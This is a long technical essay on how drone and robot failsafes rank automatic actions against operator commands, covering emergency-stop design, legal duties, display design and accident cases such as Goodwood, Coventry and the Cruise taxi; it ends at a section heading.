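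The definition therefore requires both essential equipment and actual battle, but it doesn't specify who may decide that these conditions are met. The handbook is guidance that contractors don't have to follow.

The handbook also defines an interlock narrowly, as an automatic switch that removes all power when someone opens a door or cover. The switch protects the technician rather than the equipment, so bypassing it could expose a person to live parts, a much greater risk than burning out a motor. For assemblies operating above 500 volts, the handbook recommends interlocks that nobody can bypass.

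A military generator manual, *TM 9-6115-668-13*, describes such a switch, called BATTLE SHORT. Turning it on lights an indicator and opens contacts that keep several relays from operating. This is probably meant to stop a fault signal from shutting the generator down. The operator can still use the starter in this mode. The light matters because a crew that takes over later needs to know that the generator's automatic protection may be off.

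A similar switch could be useful on some civilian machines if it bypassed only protections for the machine itself. A rescue team searching for a swimmer could reasonably choose to burn out a drone's motors over open water, but not over a crowded beach.

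## Ranking automatic actions against the operator's commands

A switch that bypasses a machine's protections puts the operator's judgement above the automatic actions. Most drones have no such switch, so their designers have to write the ranking into the software. They need one rule for which automatic action takes priority when several failsafes trigger together, and another for whether the operator can overrule it. The rules interact, because after an operator cancels one action, a different one may start a minute later, or none may start at all.

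### When several failsafes trigger

PX4 ranks its actions by severity, so a landing takes priority over a return, regardless of what triggered either one. *PX4-Autopilot — Failsafe Priority Framework*, an outside contributor's draft change to the software, gives examples. If the battery reaches its emergency level while the drone is outside its geofence, the drone lands where it is, even if the owner set the geofence to trigger a return. If the drone is already returning because of its battery and then crosses the geofence, the crossing only produces a warning, so the return continues without another hold. A landing triggered during a return starts immediately.

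When a drone can't carry out an automatic action, the software moves to the next more severe one, not the next less severe one as written in the draft. The draft's own severity numbers are 6 for a return, 7 for a landing and 8 for a blind descent. An owner who took the draft's sentence literally would expect a drone that can't return to hold its position.

In the code in the draft, a decision made before takeoff can also outrank a failsafe. If the owner has allowed the motors to start on a low battery, PX4 doesn't act on the level the battery had already reached. A drone that takes off at 6% won't immediately turn back under the 7% rule, but it will still land at 5%.

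PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, the guide for version 1.13, describes an older approach. If a failsafe triggered while the drone was already responding to another, the software ignored the action the owner had configured for the later one. Separate code chose the response, and it might switch the drone to a manual mode so that the user could manage the recovery. The guide's example is a low battery during a return caused by radio loss, when the pilot may be unable to control the drone. An owner who still flies version 1.13 can't assume that the most severe action will take precedence.

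Hovermap, a laser-scanning unit that can also fly the drone carrying it, ranks faults instead of actions. Its maker, Emesent, lists 19 failsafes in numbered order. Only one can be active at a time, and the lowest number takes priority. A critical battery is number 8 and makes the drone land, while a low battery is number 12 and sends it home. Numbers 1 to 4 concern Hovermap's control of the drone, and they belong at the top because Hovermap can't carry out any of the other responses without that control.

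This list usually gives the same result as PX4's ranking, because a critical battery and a complete loss of navigation, which both make the drone land, rank above every fault that sends it home. A numbered list is also easier to read, since an owner can look up any two faults and see which takes precedence, but the designer has to check that each pair makes sense. When less than 5 GB of storage remains, failsafe 16 sends the drone home. If the space falls below 2 GB on the way, failsafe 15 takes precedence, but Emesent lists no automatic response for it and only tells the operator to land. It is unclear whether the return continues. If Hovermap ranked actions instead, a failsafe with no action could not override a return.

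According to ArduPilot's battery guide, the battery failsafe does nothing if the vehicle is already returning or landing. Read literally, this would keep a drone that is flying home from landing at the second, lower threshold, although the guide suggests returning at the first threshold and landing at the second. The rule probably means only that the drone won't restart an action already under way, but an owner should test this before relying on it.

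The same guide describes a more dangerous exception. In two manual modes, Stabilize and Acro, the battery failsafe stops the motors if the throttle is at zero, instead of taking the action the owner chose. This is sensible on the ground, but a pilot who closes the throttle in flight to descend quickly could lose all power if the failsafe triggers.

### What the operator can cancel

PX4 and ArduPilot both let the operator cancel most automatic actions by switching modes. A PX4 drone usually holds position first, which gives the operator time to cancel, but an ArduPilot drone changes mode as soon as its battery failsafe triggers.

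If a pilot cancels the battery failsafe on an ArduPilot drone with no second battery threshold, the failsafe won't trigger again until the pilot restarts the autopilot. A pilot who cancels a false alarm two minutes after takeoff will therefore have no battery failsafe for the rest of the flight. Hovermap's low-battery return also won't trigger again during a flight once the operator aborts it, but its critical-battery landing still works.

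The operator can abort a Hovermap return in the app or by flicking the mode switch out of Hovermap mode and back twice, which is hard to do by accident. Emesent labels both the critical-battery landing and the landing after a complete loss of navigation "not abort-able". After a loss of navigation, however, it tells the operator to take manual control, which apparently overrides Hovermap. For a critical battery, it tells the operator only to monitor the landing.

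DJI treats the return and the landing differently. On the Matrice 4, the pilot can cancel a low-battery return by pressing the return or pause button, or by pulling the pitch stick all the way back. The same stick movement does nothing during PX4's hold, so a pilot who flies both systems could easily confuse the two.

The forced landing is stricter because the Matrice 4's pilot can steer and slow it but not cancel it. The current manuals for the larger Matrice 400 (DJI (2025)) and the Matrice 4D, which flies from an unattended dock (DJI (2025)), repeat this rule. The drone also rejects a return command once the landing has begun. That could explain why the return button did nothing for the pilot who lost sight of a drone after inspecting a power line, although the account doesn't include the drone's model.

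DJI's manuals are less clear about whether raising the throttle can stop the descent. The older Mavic Pro manual mentions only that the pilot can change the drone's orientation. The three current manuals warn pilots not to keep pushing the throttle up, which makes sense only if the throttle can delay the landing for a long time. In *How do you cancel the RTH when it is safer to land*, a Mavic pilots' forum thread, a user reports that full throttle made the drone climb slowly during a forced landing. With DJI's motion controller, the descent stops for as long as the pilot presses the accelerator.

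On at least some models, then, the pilot can't cancel the landing but can delay it until the battery runs out. DJI should say plainly which models work this way, so that a pilot who needs ten more seconds to clear a road doesn't have to find out during the landing.

An operator can also overrule a failsafe without realising it. Zab Devin 2, a DJI forum user, quotes a 2021 reply from DJI staff saying that the low-battery return doesn't work in manual mode, so the pilot has to fly the drone home. They complain that the relevant part of the manual didn't mention this.

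An operator may be entitled to cancel a drone's automatic return but have no means of doing so. This can happen with a drone based in a dock, whose operator may be many kilometres away and can cancel a return only after gaining control of the drone in DJI's FlightHub 2 software. If FlightHub 2 crashes while the radio link is still working, the drone carries on with its task until a low battery sends it home.

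### A search drone over a casualty

Suppose a search team has found a casualty on a hillside 1,500 m from the launch point. It is dark, and a rescue party is walking towards the drone's spotlight. When the drone reaches its return threshold, the party still needs four more minutes, and the operator wants the drone to stay.

The drone is the one from the earlier battery example. A full battery lasts 25 minutes, and the drone is 60 m up in still air. It needs 150 seconds to fly home and 40 to descend, so PX4's distance-aware trigger acts when the remaining flight time falls to

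1.1 × 190 + 100 = 309 seconds

or 20.6% of the battery. The clock in the table starts at that moment.

The PX4 drone uses the recommended battery action, and its battery's capacity has been entered. The ArduPilot drone returns at 20% battery, as ArduPilot suggests, and its owner has added a landing at 5%. DJI calculates its thresholds from the drone's height and distance. The Matrice 4 in the table is assumed to keep no reserve, so a real one would act earlier. The operator cancels every return as soon as it starts.

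| Time (min:s) | Charge | PX4 | ArduPilot | DJI Matrice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 20.6% | Holds, then returns | | |
| 0:09 | 20% | | Returns at once | |
| 1:24 | 15% | Warns | | |
| 1:59 | 12.7% | | | Warns, then returns after a countdown |
| 3:24 | 7% | Holds, then returns | | |
| 3:54 | 5% | Lands | Lands | |
| 4:29 | 2.7% | | | Lands, and the operator can't cancel |
| 5:09 | 0% | Battery empty | Battery empty | Battery empty |

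In the first minute, the PX4 drone's hold looks as if nothing has happened, because the drone was already hovering. An operator who misses the message will notice only when the spotlight moves off the casualty. The operator can regain control by switching modes. The ArduPilot drone sounds its buzzer and flashes its lights, but it is 1,500 m away, so the operator depends on the message at the ground station. The operator can cancel the return by moving the mode switch.

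At 1 minute 59 seconds, the drone has just enough charge to get home. If the operator stays any longer, it will have to land somewhere on the hillside. Only the DJI drone shows a prompt at this point, and the operator can dismiss it and stay.

In the third minute, none of the drones does anything new. This is a good time for the operator to choose a landing place and move the drone a few metres to one side, because otherwise all three will land on the casualty.

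In the fourth minute, the PX4 drone's battery falls to 7% and it should start another return, but it can no longer get back, because the flight takes 190 seconds and it has 105 left. If the operator doesn't cancel the return, the drone leaves the casualty about half a minute before the rescuers arrive, flies less than 300 m and lands in the dark. The PX4 and ArduPilot drones both begin to land at 3:54. The operator can switch out of either landing, but only in about the first 35 seconds, because the descent takes 40.

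When the rescuers arrive at 4:00, the DJI drone is still overhead. It begins its forced landing at 4:29, and the operator can steer it and slow it down. An operator who has switched the PX4 or ArduPilot drone out of its landing must land it by hand. If they forget, it falls 60 m at 5:09.

With an attentive operator, all three drones can stay long enough. They also land beside people who can carry them home, so staying need not mean losing the drone. The worst automatic action in the example is PX4's return at 7% battery. Before starting a return, the software could check whether the drone can still reach home, and land it if it can't. An owner can rehearse the whole sequence, including the mode switches, in PX4's failsafe simulator.

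### Whether any action should be final

The argument for making a landing impossible to cancel is that cancelling it so late achieves almost nothing. The DJI drone in the example begins its descent with 40 seconds of charge and needs all of it to land. If the operator could keep it hovering, the rescuers would gain at most 40 seconds of light, and the drone would then hit the ground at up to 34 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. A user in *How do you cancel the RTH when it is safer to land* argues that cancelling such a landing "could only result in a drone crash". The operator is also likely to be under pressure, as the Dutch police pilot was when he cancelled his drone's return.

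This argument depends on an accurate battery reading and a tolerable landing place. At Garstang, the drone that struck a construction worker may have had more than half its charge when it forced a landing. A user in the forum discussion describes a forced landing that began with 18% of the battery left, when the drone was 300 m away and 200 m up. If the battery reading was right, the drone could probably have reached home. An operator can cancel a needless landing with one button press, but if the drone doesn't allow this, the landing can injure somebody.

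But the pilot often has no better information than the drone. The pilot at Garstang saw the same falling percentage as the software, and at Tilbury the displayed charge was far too high. If pilots could cancel a landing whenever they distrusted the reading, some would cancel landings they needed.

The case for letting the operator sacrifice the machine is that only the operator knows what the flight is for. The software can compare the remaining charge with the distance home, but it can't weigh a £5,000 drone against a casualty's life. Most people would accept losing the drone to save the casualty, and a designer can't foresee every situation where that choice arises.

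The objection is that the operator may be risking people as well as the drone, and the nearest people here are the casualty and the rescuers. A drone that falls 60 m can hit with up to 590 joules per kilogram of its weight, well above the 80-joule threshold for fatal injury mentioned earlier. The operator can reduce this risk by first moving the drone over an empty area. That is easy over open water but much harder at night from 1,500 m away, and the software can't confirm that the area is clear.

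In the example, cancelling the return gives the drone up to four and a half more minutes above the casualty, while cancelling the forced landing would give it 40 seconds at most. Almost all the benefit of risking the drone therefore comes from cancelling the return. PX4, ArduPilot, Hovermap and DJI all allow this, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

An automatic low-battery landing that the pilot can't override is reasonable if it starts only when the drone has just enough charge to descend, and if a second measurement, such as voltage, supports the charge reading. If it starts at 18%, or on a single doubtful reading, the pilot should be able to delay it. A good way to allow this is to pause the descent while the pilot holds the throttle up. This gives an attentive pilot more time, and the drone still lands if the pilot gets distracted and lets go.

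### Treating commands as requests

A newer approach checks the operator's command before the drone acts on it. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that drones treat spoken commands, gestures and button presses as requests, because operators can give wrong or unclear commands and software can misunderstand even good ones.

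Each request corresponds to a small, limited movement. "Go left" means at most 1 m to the left, and "go up" means at most 0.5 m. The software then goes through these steps:

1. It interprets the request and estimates how confident it is in that interpretation.
2. It plans a path and predicts where the drone will be.
3. It checks the path against the terrain, other drones, and limits on speed and distance. It also checks that its own information is recent and reliable enough.
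4. If the path is unsafe, it shortens the movement along the same line until it finds a safe version, or rejects the request if there is none.
5. It keeps checking while the drone moves, and stops the drone in a hover if it detects or predicts a violation.

All the checks have to pass. A clear path isn't enough if the software is unsure what the operator said.

The proposal also keeps the drone within a sphere around an anchor point, with a radius of 5 m in the example. But the anchor moves with each new command, and no single command moves the drone more than 1 m, so in normal use the drone would never reach the edge of the sphere. A series of commands could take it any distance unless the other checks stopped it.

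Nelson and colleagues have tested a prototype only with a simulated drone in a laboratory, where it stopped or shortened movements when obstacles appeared. The model doesn't yet account for wind, GPS drift or communication delays, so the results are weak evidence of how often the prototype would wrongly refuse a command outdoors.

In its present form, the approach would not settle the casualty example, because its constraints don't include battery charge. If they did, the software could answer a request to stay by telling the operator that the drone can wait 1 minute 59 seconds and still get home, or 4 minutes 29 seconds and land on the spot. This would be much more helpful than a return that starts without explanation. But the proposal describes no way for an operator to insist after a refusal. If getting home were a fixed constraint, the operator could not risk the drone even to save a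 life. For that constraint, at least, the operator should be able to confirm the request and have the drone obey.

### What the law requires

US and EU law both make a person responsible for the flight, but neither gives that person a general right to cancel a failsafe. In the United States, Part 107 covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). It makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it. The pilot must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules, and must ensure it won't cause undue danger if they lose control for any reason. Before takeoff, they must check that the drone has enough power for the planned flight.

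These are duties for the pilot, and Part 107 sets no general design standard for failsafes. The pilot of a DJI drone in a forced landing is still the final authority in law, even though the pilot can't cancel the landing. In practice, the pilot has to know what the drone will do and plan the flight around it. Part 107 lets a pilot break its rules as far as necessary in an in-flight emergency, but that permission doesn't change how the software behaves. It may not cover the casualty example, where the emergency is on the ground.

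EU law defines the remote pilot as the person responsible for the safe conduct of the flight. When the drone flies automatically, the pilot must monitor its course and remain able to intervene and change it at any time. However, under EU guidance, a flight doesn't count as autonomous merely because the pilot can't intervene during an emergency procedure or after losing the link. A forced landing that nobody can cancel can therefore be part of an ordinary piloted flight. Search and rescue by public authorities generally falls outside the EU rules, so national law may determine what the operator in the example can do.

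The EU also sets product rules for drones that carry a class label from C0 to C6, and they vary a good deal:

- **C1, C2 and C3**, which include many camera drones, must warn the pilot about a low battery early enough for a safe landing. If the link fails, the drone must recover it or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. The rules don't say whether a low battery should trigger a return or whether the pilot can cancel one.
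- **C4**, intended mainly for model aircraft, may not have automatic control modes apart from stabilisation and a limited response to a lost link. This appears to rule out an automatic low-battery return.
- **C5 and C6**, for some higher-risk operations, must give the pilot a way to end the flight that works independently of the autopilot.

The C5 and C6 rules guarantee that a person can bring the drone down, without guaranteeing in any class that they can keep it flying. This makes sense for rules meant mainly to protect other people, and it leaves manufacturers to decide whether protecting the drone or completing its task comes first.

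The United States is also preparing Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Congress had set a deadline of 7 December (Gayed, 2026, *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*). Until the rule takes effect, most such flights need individual permission from the FAA.

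The version that the FAA proposed in August 2025 would give an operations supervisor overall responsibility, while flight coordinators would oversee the drones and step in when necessary. Software would fly the drones, and coordinators would give it simple commands, such as hold, return or land, instead of using control sticks. The software's ranking of those commands against its own failsafes would therefore matter even more than it does now.

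Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, lists emergency response among the fields the rule could transform. A coordinator using a drone to watch over a casualty might then have a "hold" command but no control sticks. If an automatic low-battery return outranked that command, the drone would leave the casualty even though the coordinator had told it to hold.

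## Stop commands, and machines that are not safe when stopped

In a factory, a human's emergency stop command outranks everything a robot does by itself. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. It must not disable other protections, such as a device that frees a trapped person. The rule works because an arm bolted to the floor is usually safest when it isn't moving. But a drone falls if its motors stop, a legged robot collapses, and a car may stop across a railway line or on top of somebody.

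### Emergency and protective stops in factories

The usual control for an emergency stop is a red button on a yellow background. A protective stop needs no button and might happen when a worker opens a gate or walks through a light curtain. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires both kinds of stop. Its 2025 edition also includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, where protective stops can happen many times a shift.

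Protective stops and emergency stops differ most in how the robot starts again. After a protective stop, the robot may resume by itself once the area is clear, if the safety design allows it. After an emergency stop, somebody has to release the button and then give a separate command to start.

Either kind of stop can remove power at once or bring the machine to rest first. Engineers use three categories from the standard for machines' electrical equipment:

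- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to rest, then removes it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on so that it can hold its position.

A category 1 stop is often gentler and can be quicker, because the motors help brake. But it relies on a controller that may have caused the problem, so designers usually add a timer that cuts the power if the machine hasn't stopped in time. ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

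A drone's closest equivalent to a category 2 stop is hovering, which would not qualify as an emergency stop under the standard. Its closest equivalent to a category 1 stop is landing, which takes 40 seconds from 60 m in the earlier battery example, and a category 0 stop would make it fall.

According to the European Commission, the 2006 edition of the standard covered all machinery except hand-held and hand-guided machines and those where an emergency stop "would not lessen the risk". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has a similar exception and applies from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, an emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The manufacturer of a two-legged robot must therefore account for the risk that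 the robot will fall if the stop cuts its power.

The regulation also covers mobile machines that drive themselves. If such a machine has a remote supervisor, that person may stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position. These options better suit a machine that can stop in the wrong place. However, the regulation excludes aircraft and most road vehicles, so drones and driverless cars need their own rules.

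### Stopping a drone's motors in flight

PX4 has a kill switch that immediately cuts all motor outputs. If the pilot moves the switch back within five seconds, the motors restart. Otherwise, the drone disarms, and its motors stay off until the pilot arms it again.

Most falls last less than five seconds. A drone at 60 m reaches the ground in about 3.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. If its motors can lift twice its weight, it needs as much height to stop as it has already fallen, so the pilot has to restart them within about 2.5 seconds. Even that assumes the drone is still upright and the motors respond instantly. The five-second window is useful for immediately undoing an accidental press of the switch, but not for reconsidering a deliberate stop.

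PX4's arm/disarm switch is more limited. In three manual modes it stops the motors at once, even in the air, but in position mode and the autonomous modes it has no effect until the drone has landed. This division is sensible because pilots disarm a drone after every flight, and a routine action shouldn't be able to bring one down.

PX4 also has a kill gesture, off by default, in which the pilot holds the sticks in a set position. The pilot can't undo it without rebooting the autopilot.

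### A kill switch with no effect

The Airspeeder Mk II was a 95 kg, 3 m long electric quadcopter that the Australian company Alauda built as a scale model of a racing aircraft. On 4 July 2019, Alauda demonstrated it to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. According to the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the crew tested the kill switch before takeoff and it worked.

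Just over a minute into the flight, the aircraft levelled off mid-turn without any command. The pilot told the colleague beside him, who operated the kill switch, but the switch had no effect. The aircraft climbed for about four and a half minutes to roughly 8,000 feet, where airliners waiting to land at Gatwick fly holding patterns. Then its battery ran out, and it crashed in a field 40 m from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt.

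The AAIB's *Final Report UAV vicinity Goodwood* (2021) records that investigators couldn't establish why the pilot lost control. A lost radio link would fit what people saw. The aircraft was designed to level itself if it lost the signal and hold the throttle at the last command. A quadcopter needs extra thrust in a turn, about 15% more at a 30° bank, so levelling off with the throttle still set for the turn would make it climb. Alauda had not fitted satellite positioning or a return-to-home function, so the kill switch was the only backup.

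The kill switch was a poor one. The operator had to type a command into a laptop with a bare transmitter hanging from its USB cable. The link ran one way, so nobody could tell that it had failed until they needed it. On the aircraft, the receiver sat on a prototyping board full of loose jumper wires, and the failure of any one of them could disable the switch. The relay was also set up so that the flight controller stayed powered if the kill switch lost power.

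A factory stop circuit normally works the opposite way, so a broken wire stops the machine. A drone with the same arrangement would fall at every radio dropout. That would still have been the better choice at Goodwood, because the aircraft was supposed to stay below 20 m over a cleared area, and a crash there was the planned response to a loss of control. Over a crowd, neither arrangement would be acceptable, and the aircraft would need some way to land under control.

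The safety margins were also too small for the people involved. Alauda calculated that, at its speed limit of 11 m/s and a height of 20 m, the aircraft would travel 22 m after the motors stopped. The Civil Aviation Authority confirmed the figure, but the calculation allowed no time for anyone to react. The AAIB worked out how quickly the operator would have to act:

| Aircraft's speed | To stay within the 45 m buffer | To fall short of the guests, 75 m away |
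|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s (the limit) | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 16.7 m/s (the maximum in Alauda's own documents) | 0.7 s | 2.5 s |

Alauda's written procedure for a lost signal could hardly be completed in any of these times. The pilot would repeat "DARK" over the radio while spotters looked for people in the way. He would then move closer to try to regain the connection, and call "kill" only if that failed. The procedure was reasonable only for a slow aircraft with plenty of room around it.

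The regulator had noticed the reliance on a kill switch but approved the flights the day before the accident without inspecting the aircraft. Urban Air Mobility News lists the AAIB's 15 recommendations, which include a physical examination and a test flight before the regulator authorises an unfamiliar aircraft. The AAIB also recommended radio surveys for aircraft whose safety systems depend on a radio link. A survey would help, but the crew would learn more from a link that reports its status throughout the flight.

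### A stop command from a forgotten controller

The Phoenix Wings Orca, a winged cargo drone, crashed for the opposite reason. On 25 March 2025, it was approaching a landing site next to a hospital in Coventry on its sixth consecutive flight. Its crew were preparing to demonstrate flights beyond the pilot's sight. They included a remote pilot and a "safety remote pilot", each with a controller.

The safety pilot's controller was still set to disarm when the drone took off. This had no effect until the drone flew within the controller's range. According to the AAIB (2025), the setting and a software bug together cut power to the motors. The drone stalled and fell from 60 m into a wood. The shutdown also disabled the emergency parachute, which might have slowed the fall.

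Disabling a drone's parachute on the ground makes sense because it protects anyone handling the drone from an unexpected release. In the air, however, the disarm command stopped the motors and disabled the parachute. The drone's software should have handled the command differently after takeoff, as PX4 does in its autonomous modes.

The software also needed a better rule for when a controller comes back into range. A switch position left over from before takeoff is poor evidence that anyone wants to stop the motors now. The drone could instead wait for the safety pilot to move the switch to "armed" and back. This would delay an intended stop by a second or so, but the delay is worth accepting to keep a forgotten switch setting from making the drone fall.

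### Stopping and owning a robot dog

Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, drops if its motors lose power while it is standing. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* therefore gives programs that supervise the robot three "stop levels":

- CUT removes motor power immediately.
- SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to stop and sit down before it removes power.
- NONE allows the motors to have power, but doesn't switch them on.

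Each supervising program, or "endpoint", has to check in regularly. Every reply from the robot includes a number, and the program's next message must contain that number with all its binary digits flipped. If a program freezes and keeps repeating an old message, its answers will be wrong and won't reset the robot's timer. The robot turns off motor power if an endpoint misses its deadline or withholds permission. The Airspeeder's kill switch lacked this health check.

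The motors can't start until every registered endpoint has reported NONE. A similar check on the Orca, covering both controllers, would probably have caught the safety pilot's setting before takeoff. The check would have to work differently in flight, though, because a drone that flies out of one controller's range can't treat the lost signal as a stop command.

If the deadline is too short, brief radio interference can make the robot fall, and if it is too long, the robot may keep walking after its supervisor has lost contact. Boston Dynamics allows a deadline of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, for the endpoint that the robot's firmware checks. A deadline that long is almost useless, but a developer annoyed by false stops could be tempted to set one.

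Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes a gentler protection for a more common problem, the failure of a control program. Programs should send short commands and keep renewing them, so that if the program fails, Spot stands still instead of losing motor power as it does when the stop link fails. The document also warns that changing the stop settings while the motors are on cuts their power abruptly, which could surprise a developer who thinks of the change as purely administrative.

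Since software release 3.3, developers have been able to run Spot without any software endpoints. Spot still has a physical stop button, located at the rear of the chassis according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. It works without a network, but someone has to get close enough to press it, and the robot then drops next to them.

A separate scheme determines which program can move the robot. In Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a program must hold a "lease" before Spot will accept its movement commands. Only one program can control a given part of the robot at a time, but different programs can control the legs and the arm. Each lease has a number that rises with each change of owner, and the robot rejects commands with an old number. If a tablet loses its lease to another program, its joystick no longer moves the robot.

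The owner also has to keep renewing the lease. If it doesn't renew for too long, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may take it. A program can also take a lease that is still in use, but Boston Dynamics reserves this for "a human who is aware of what they're taking control from". Other companies' software may make taking a lease less deliberate. DroneDeploy, which makes robot-control software, describes an "acquire" command that takes the lease by force if another program holds it, though an operator could reasonably think the command only requests the lease.

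A supervisor can cut the power without first taking the lease to drive. That is the right arrangement, since the person who sees the danger may not be the one steering. But it also means that lease rules can't prevent a mistaken stop, so designers have to do that in the stop path itself, with checks before starting and clear rules for reconnection.

### Robots that need power to balance

Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, used to fall over when it lost communication with its safety controller. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that its engineers first gave Digit a remote emergency stop and later added a safety controller outside the robot. They then moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also acts when Digit loses communication.

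Heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a controlled stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. Agility still kept people out of Digit's reach with physical barriers. A controlled stop needs working motors and software, so a fault in either could still make the robot fall.

The latest model, Digit 5, is meant to work without the barriers. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that it watches for people and moves away, stops or sits down in response. Sitting makes it safer to cut the robot's power because it has a much shorter distance to fall, although the headline makes the response sound like an emotion.

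Digit has to sit down before a person reaches it. If sitting took three seconds and somebody approached at 1.5 m/s, Digit would have to detect them at least 4.5 m away. Detecting someone at that distance is easy in an open aisle but harder at a blind corner, where the robot would do better to slow down in advance.

No published safety standard yet covers these machines properly. In its proposal for a new one, ISO pointed out that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026, according to ISO. It covers industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power.

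The draft applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it does not cover shops, homes or streets. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A legged robot steered entirely by hand therefore seems to be excluded, although it collapses just as easily. A planned second part will cover how to install these robots safely in a workplace. Agility is helping to write the standard. Its experience of falls should be useful, but it also has a commercial interest in how strict the rules are.

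### A car that moved after it had stopped

A road vehicle can be dangerous if it moves again too soon after stopping. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

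Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause and published the findings in January 2024. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the taxi was programmed to pull out of traffic. After a frontal collision, it should have stayed where it was. The woman's legs were still in view of one of the taxi's cameras, but the software didn't keep track of her. The taxi finally stopped because it detected abnormal wheel movement, which it treated as a fault in the vehicle.

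Pulling over is often a good idea, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another collision, and San Francisco's fire department had complained that year about driverless cars blocking its crews. But after a collision, the car should not move until its software has very good evidence that nobody is under or beside it. Moving over a person can kill them, while waiting for a remote worker to check the cameras might block a lane for a few minutes.

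The factory rule for restarting would have helped here more than the rule for stopping. Under the restart rule, a machine stays still after an emergency stop until a person deliberately starts it again. The taxi treated its stop as a brief pause, and no person had to approve its next movement. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so they would remain stationary after a similar collision. A designer can still allow exceptions, such as moving off a railway crossing, but these should depend on where the car is rather than on a guess about which side of it was hit.

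### What a stop design has to specify

Designers have to decide who can trigger the stop. A factory can put buttons within everyone's reach because a needless stop has minor consequences. A drone's kill switch should be available only to people who can judge what is below the drone, and one of them should be the pilot, because passing the order to someone else takes seconds. If two people can stop the machine, designers also have to decide what happens when their commands conflict.

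The design has to specify how the stop command reaches the machine. The stop path should share as few parts as possible with ordinary control, especially if the main controller runs a learned model, and the operator should be able to see that the path is working. The designer needs separate rules for a missing signal before the start, a signal lost during operation, and a controller that reconnects with an old setting. Stopping when the signal is lost suits a robot arm on the floor but could bring down a drone that is otherwise working properly.

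The specification for a stop command has to say what state the stop leaves the machine in, for each place the machine might be. A drone needs separate commands for hovering, landing and cutting the motors, with a guard on the motor cutoff so that nobody uses it by habit. A legged robot should sit down if there is time, and needs a clear space around it in case there isn't. The specification should also name the person who may restart the machine and list what they must check first.

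## Telling the operator and handing control back

Operators can cancel most drone failsafes by switching modes, but only if they know that the mode has changed, why it changed and which control changes it back. A pilot who hasn't noticed the change keeps moving sticks that may do nothing. At Young Harris, the pilot kept switching return mode back on. The police pilot at Poole didn't know why his drone was failing to return and cancelled the return by switching to sport mode. Even a pilot who knows the mode and the reason for the change may use the wrong control, because DJI and PX4 drones respond to different controls.

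Sometimes the right control doesn't work in the current mode. On 2 April 2024, a Malloy T005, an experimental drone with four motors, climbed and veered left at White Waltham Airfield when its pilot selected auto mode. He tried to end the flight from the main controller, but nothing happened. CHIRP's *Software Coding?* explains that the software ignored termination commands from that controller in auto mode. The backup controller worked, but the drone hit two empty parked aircraft on its way down. The operator has since changed the software.

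Mode confusion can last for minutes because nothing looks wrong until the machine does something unexpected. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partly automated cars, calls it an automation surprise when the driver notices that the car has done something they didn't expect. A good display prevents the surprise by signalling the change before it happens.

### What the display has to show

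When a failsafe triggers, the operator needs to see:

- What triggered it. A pilot may reasonably cancel a return caused by a flight time limit, but should think harder about one caused by a failing battery.
- What the machine will do next, including any climb before it flies home.
- How much time is left, both before the action starts and before the alternatives run out.
- How to cancel, naming the actual button or switch, and whether the failsafe will still work afterwards.

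For the search drone in the earlier example, the message could read: "Battery 21%. Flying home in 10 seconds. Press pause to stay. Leave within 2 minutes to get back."

In the Poole accident, warnings appeared on the screen but didn't get the pilot to land. The drone had measured more wind than DJI's limit of 27 mph, but the app told him only to fly with caution, which he took to mean that he could continue. A separate battery message said to land as soon as possible, but he missed those words, perhaps because they disappeared too quickly. The disconnected battery still showed 97%. According to the accident report that CHIRP reprints, the AAIB asked DJI to tell pilots to land when the wind exceeds the limit, and to add a sound to safety messages. A sound can alert a pilot who is properly watching the drone instead of the screen.

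Professional pilots want much of the same information. For *SafeSpect*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2025) held design workshops with five of them. One pilot asked for an estimate of the remaining flight time, and others suggested showing the path to the landing point and the battery energy needed to fly it. Then 15 experienced drone users inspected a simulated building with a tablet and with two versions of an augmented-reality headset display. The headset made safety information easier to reach. The version that switched between a task view and a safety view also reduced mental load without making the inspection worse. But a display that changes by itself gives the pilot another thing to track, so it should change for only a few clear reasons.

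Designers can test whether a display works by pausing the task and asking operators what is happening. In *FleetScape* (2026), researchers did this with six expert drone pilots who were supervising a fleet. They asked how many drones had stopped flying automatically, why each had stopped, and how many more would probably stop in the next minute. A pilot who can answer only the first question has seen the warning but not understood it.

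### The Malloy T150 at South Scarle

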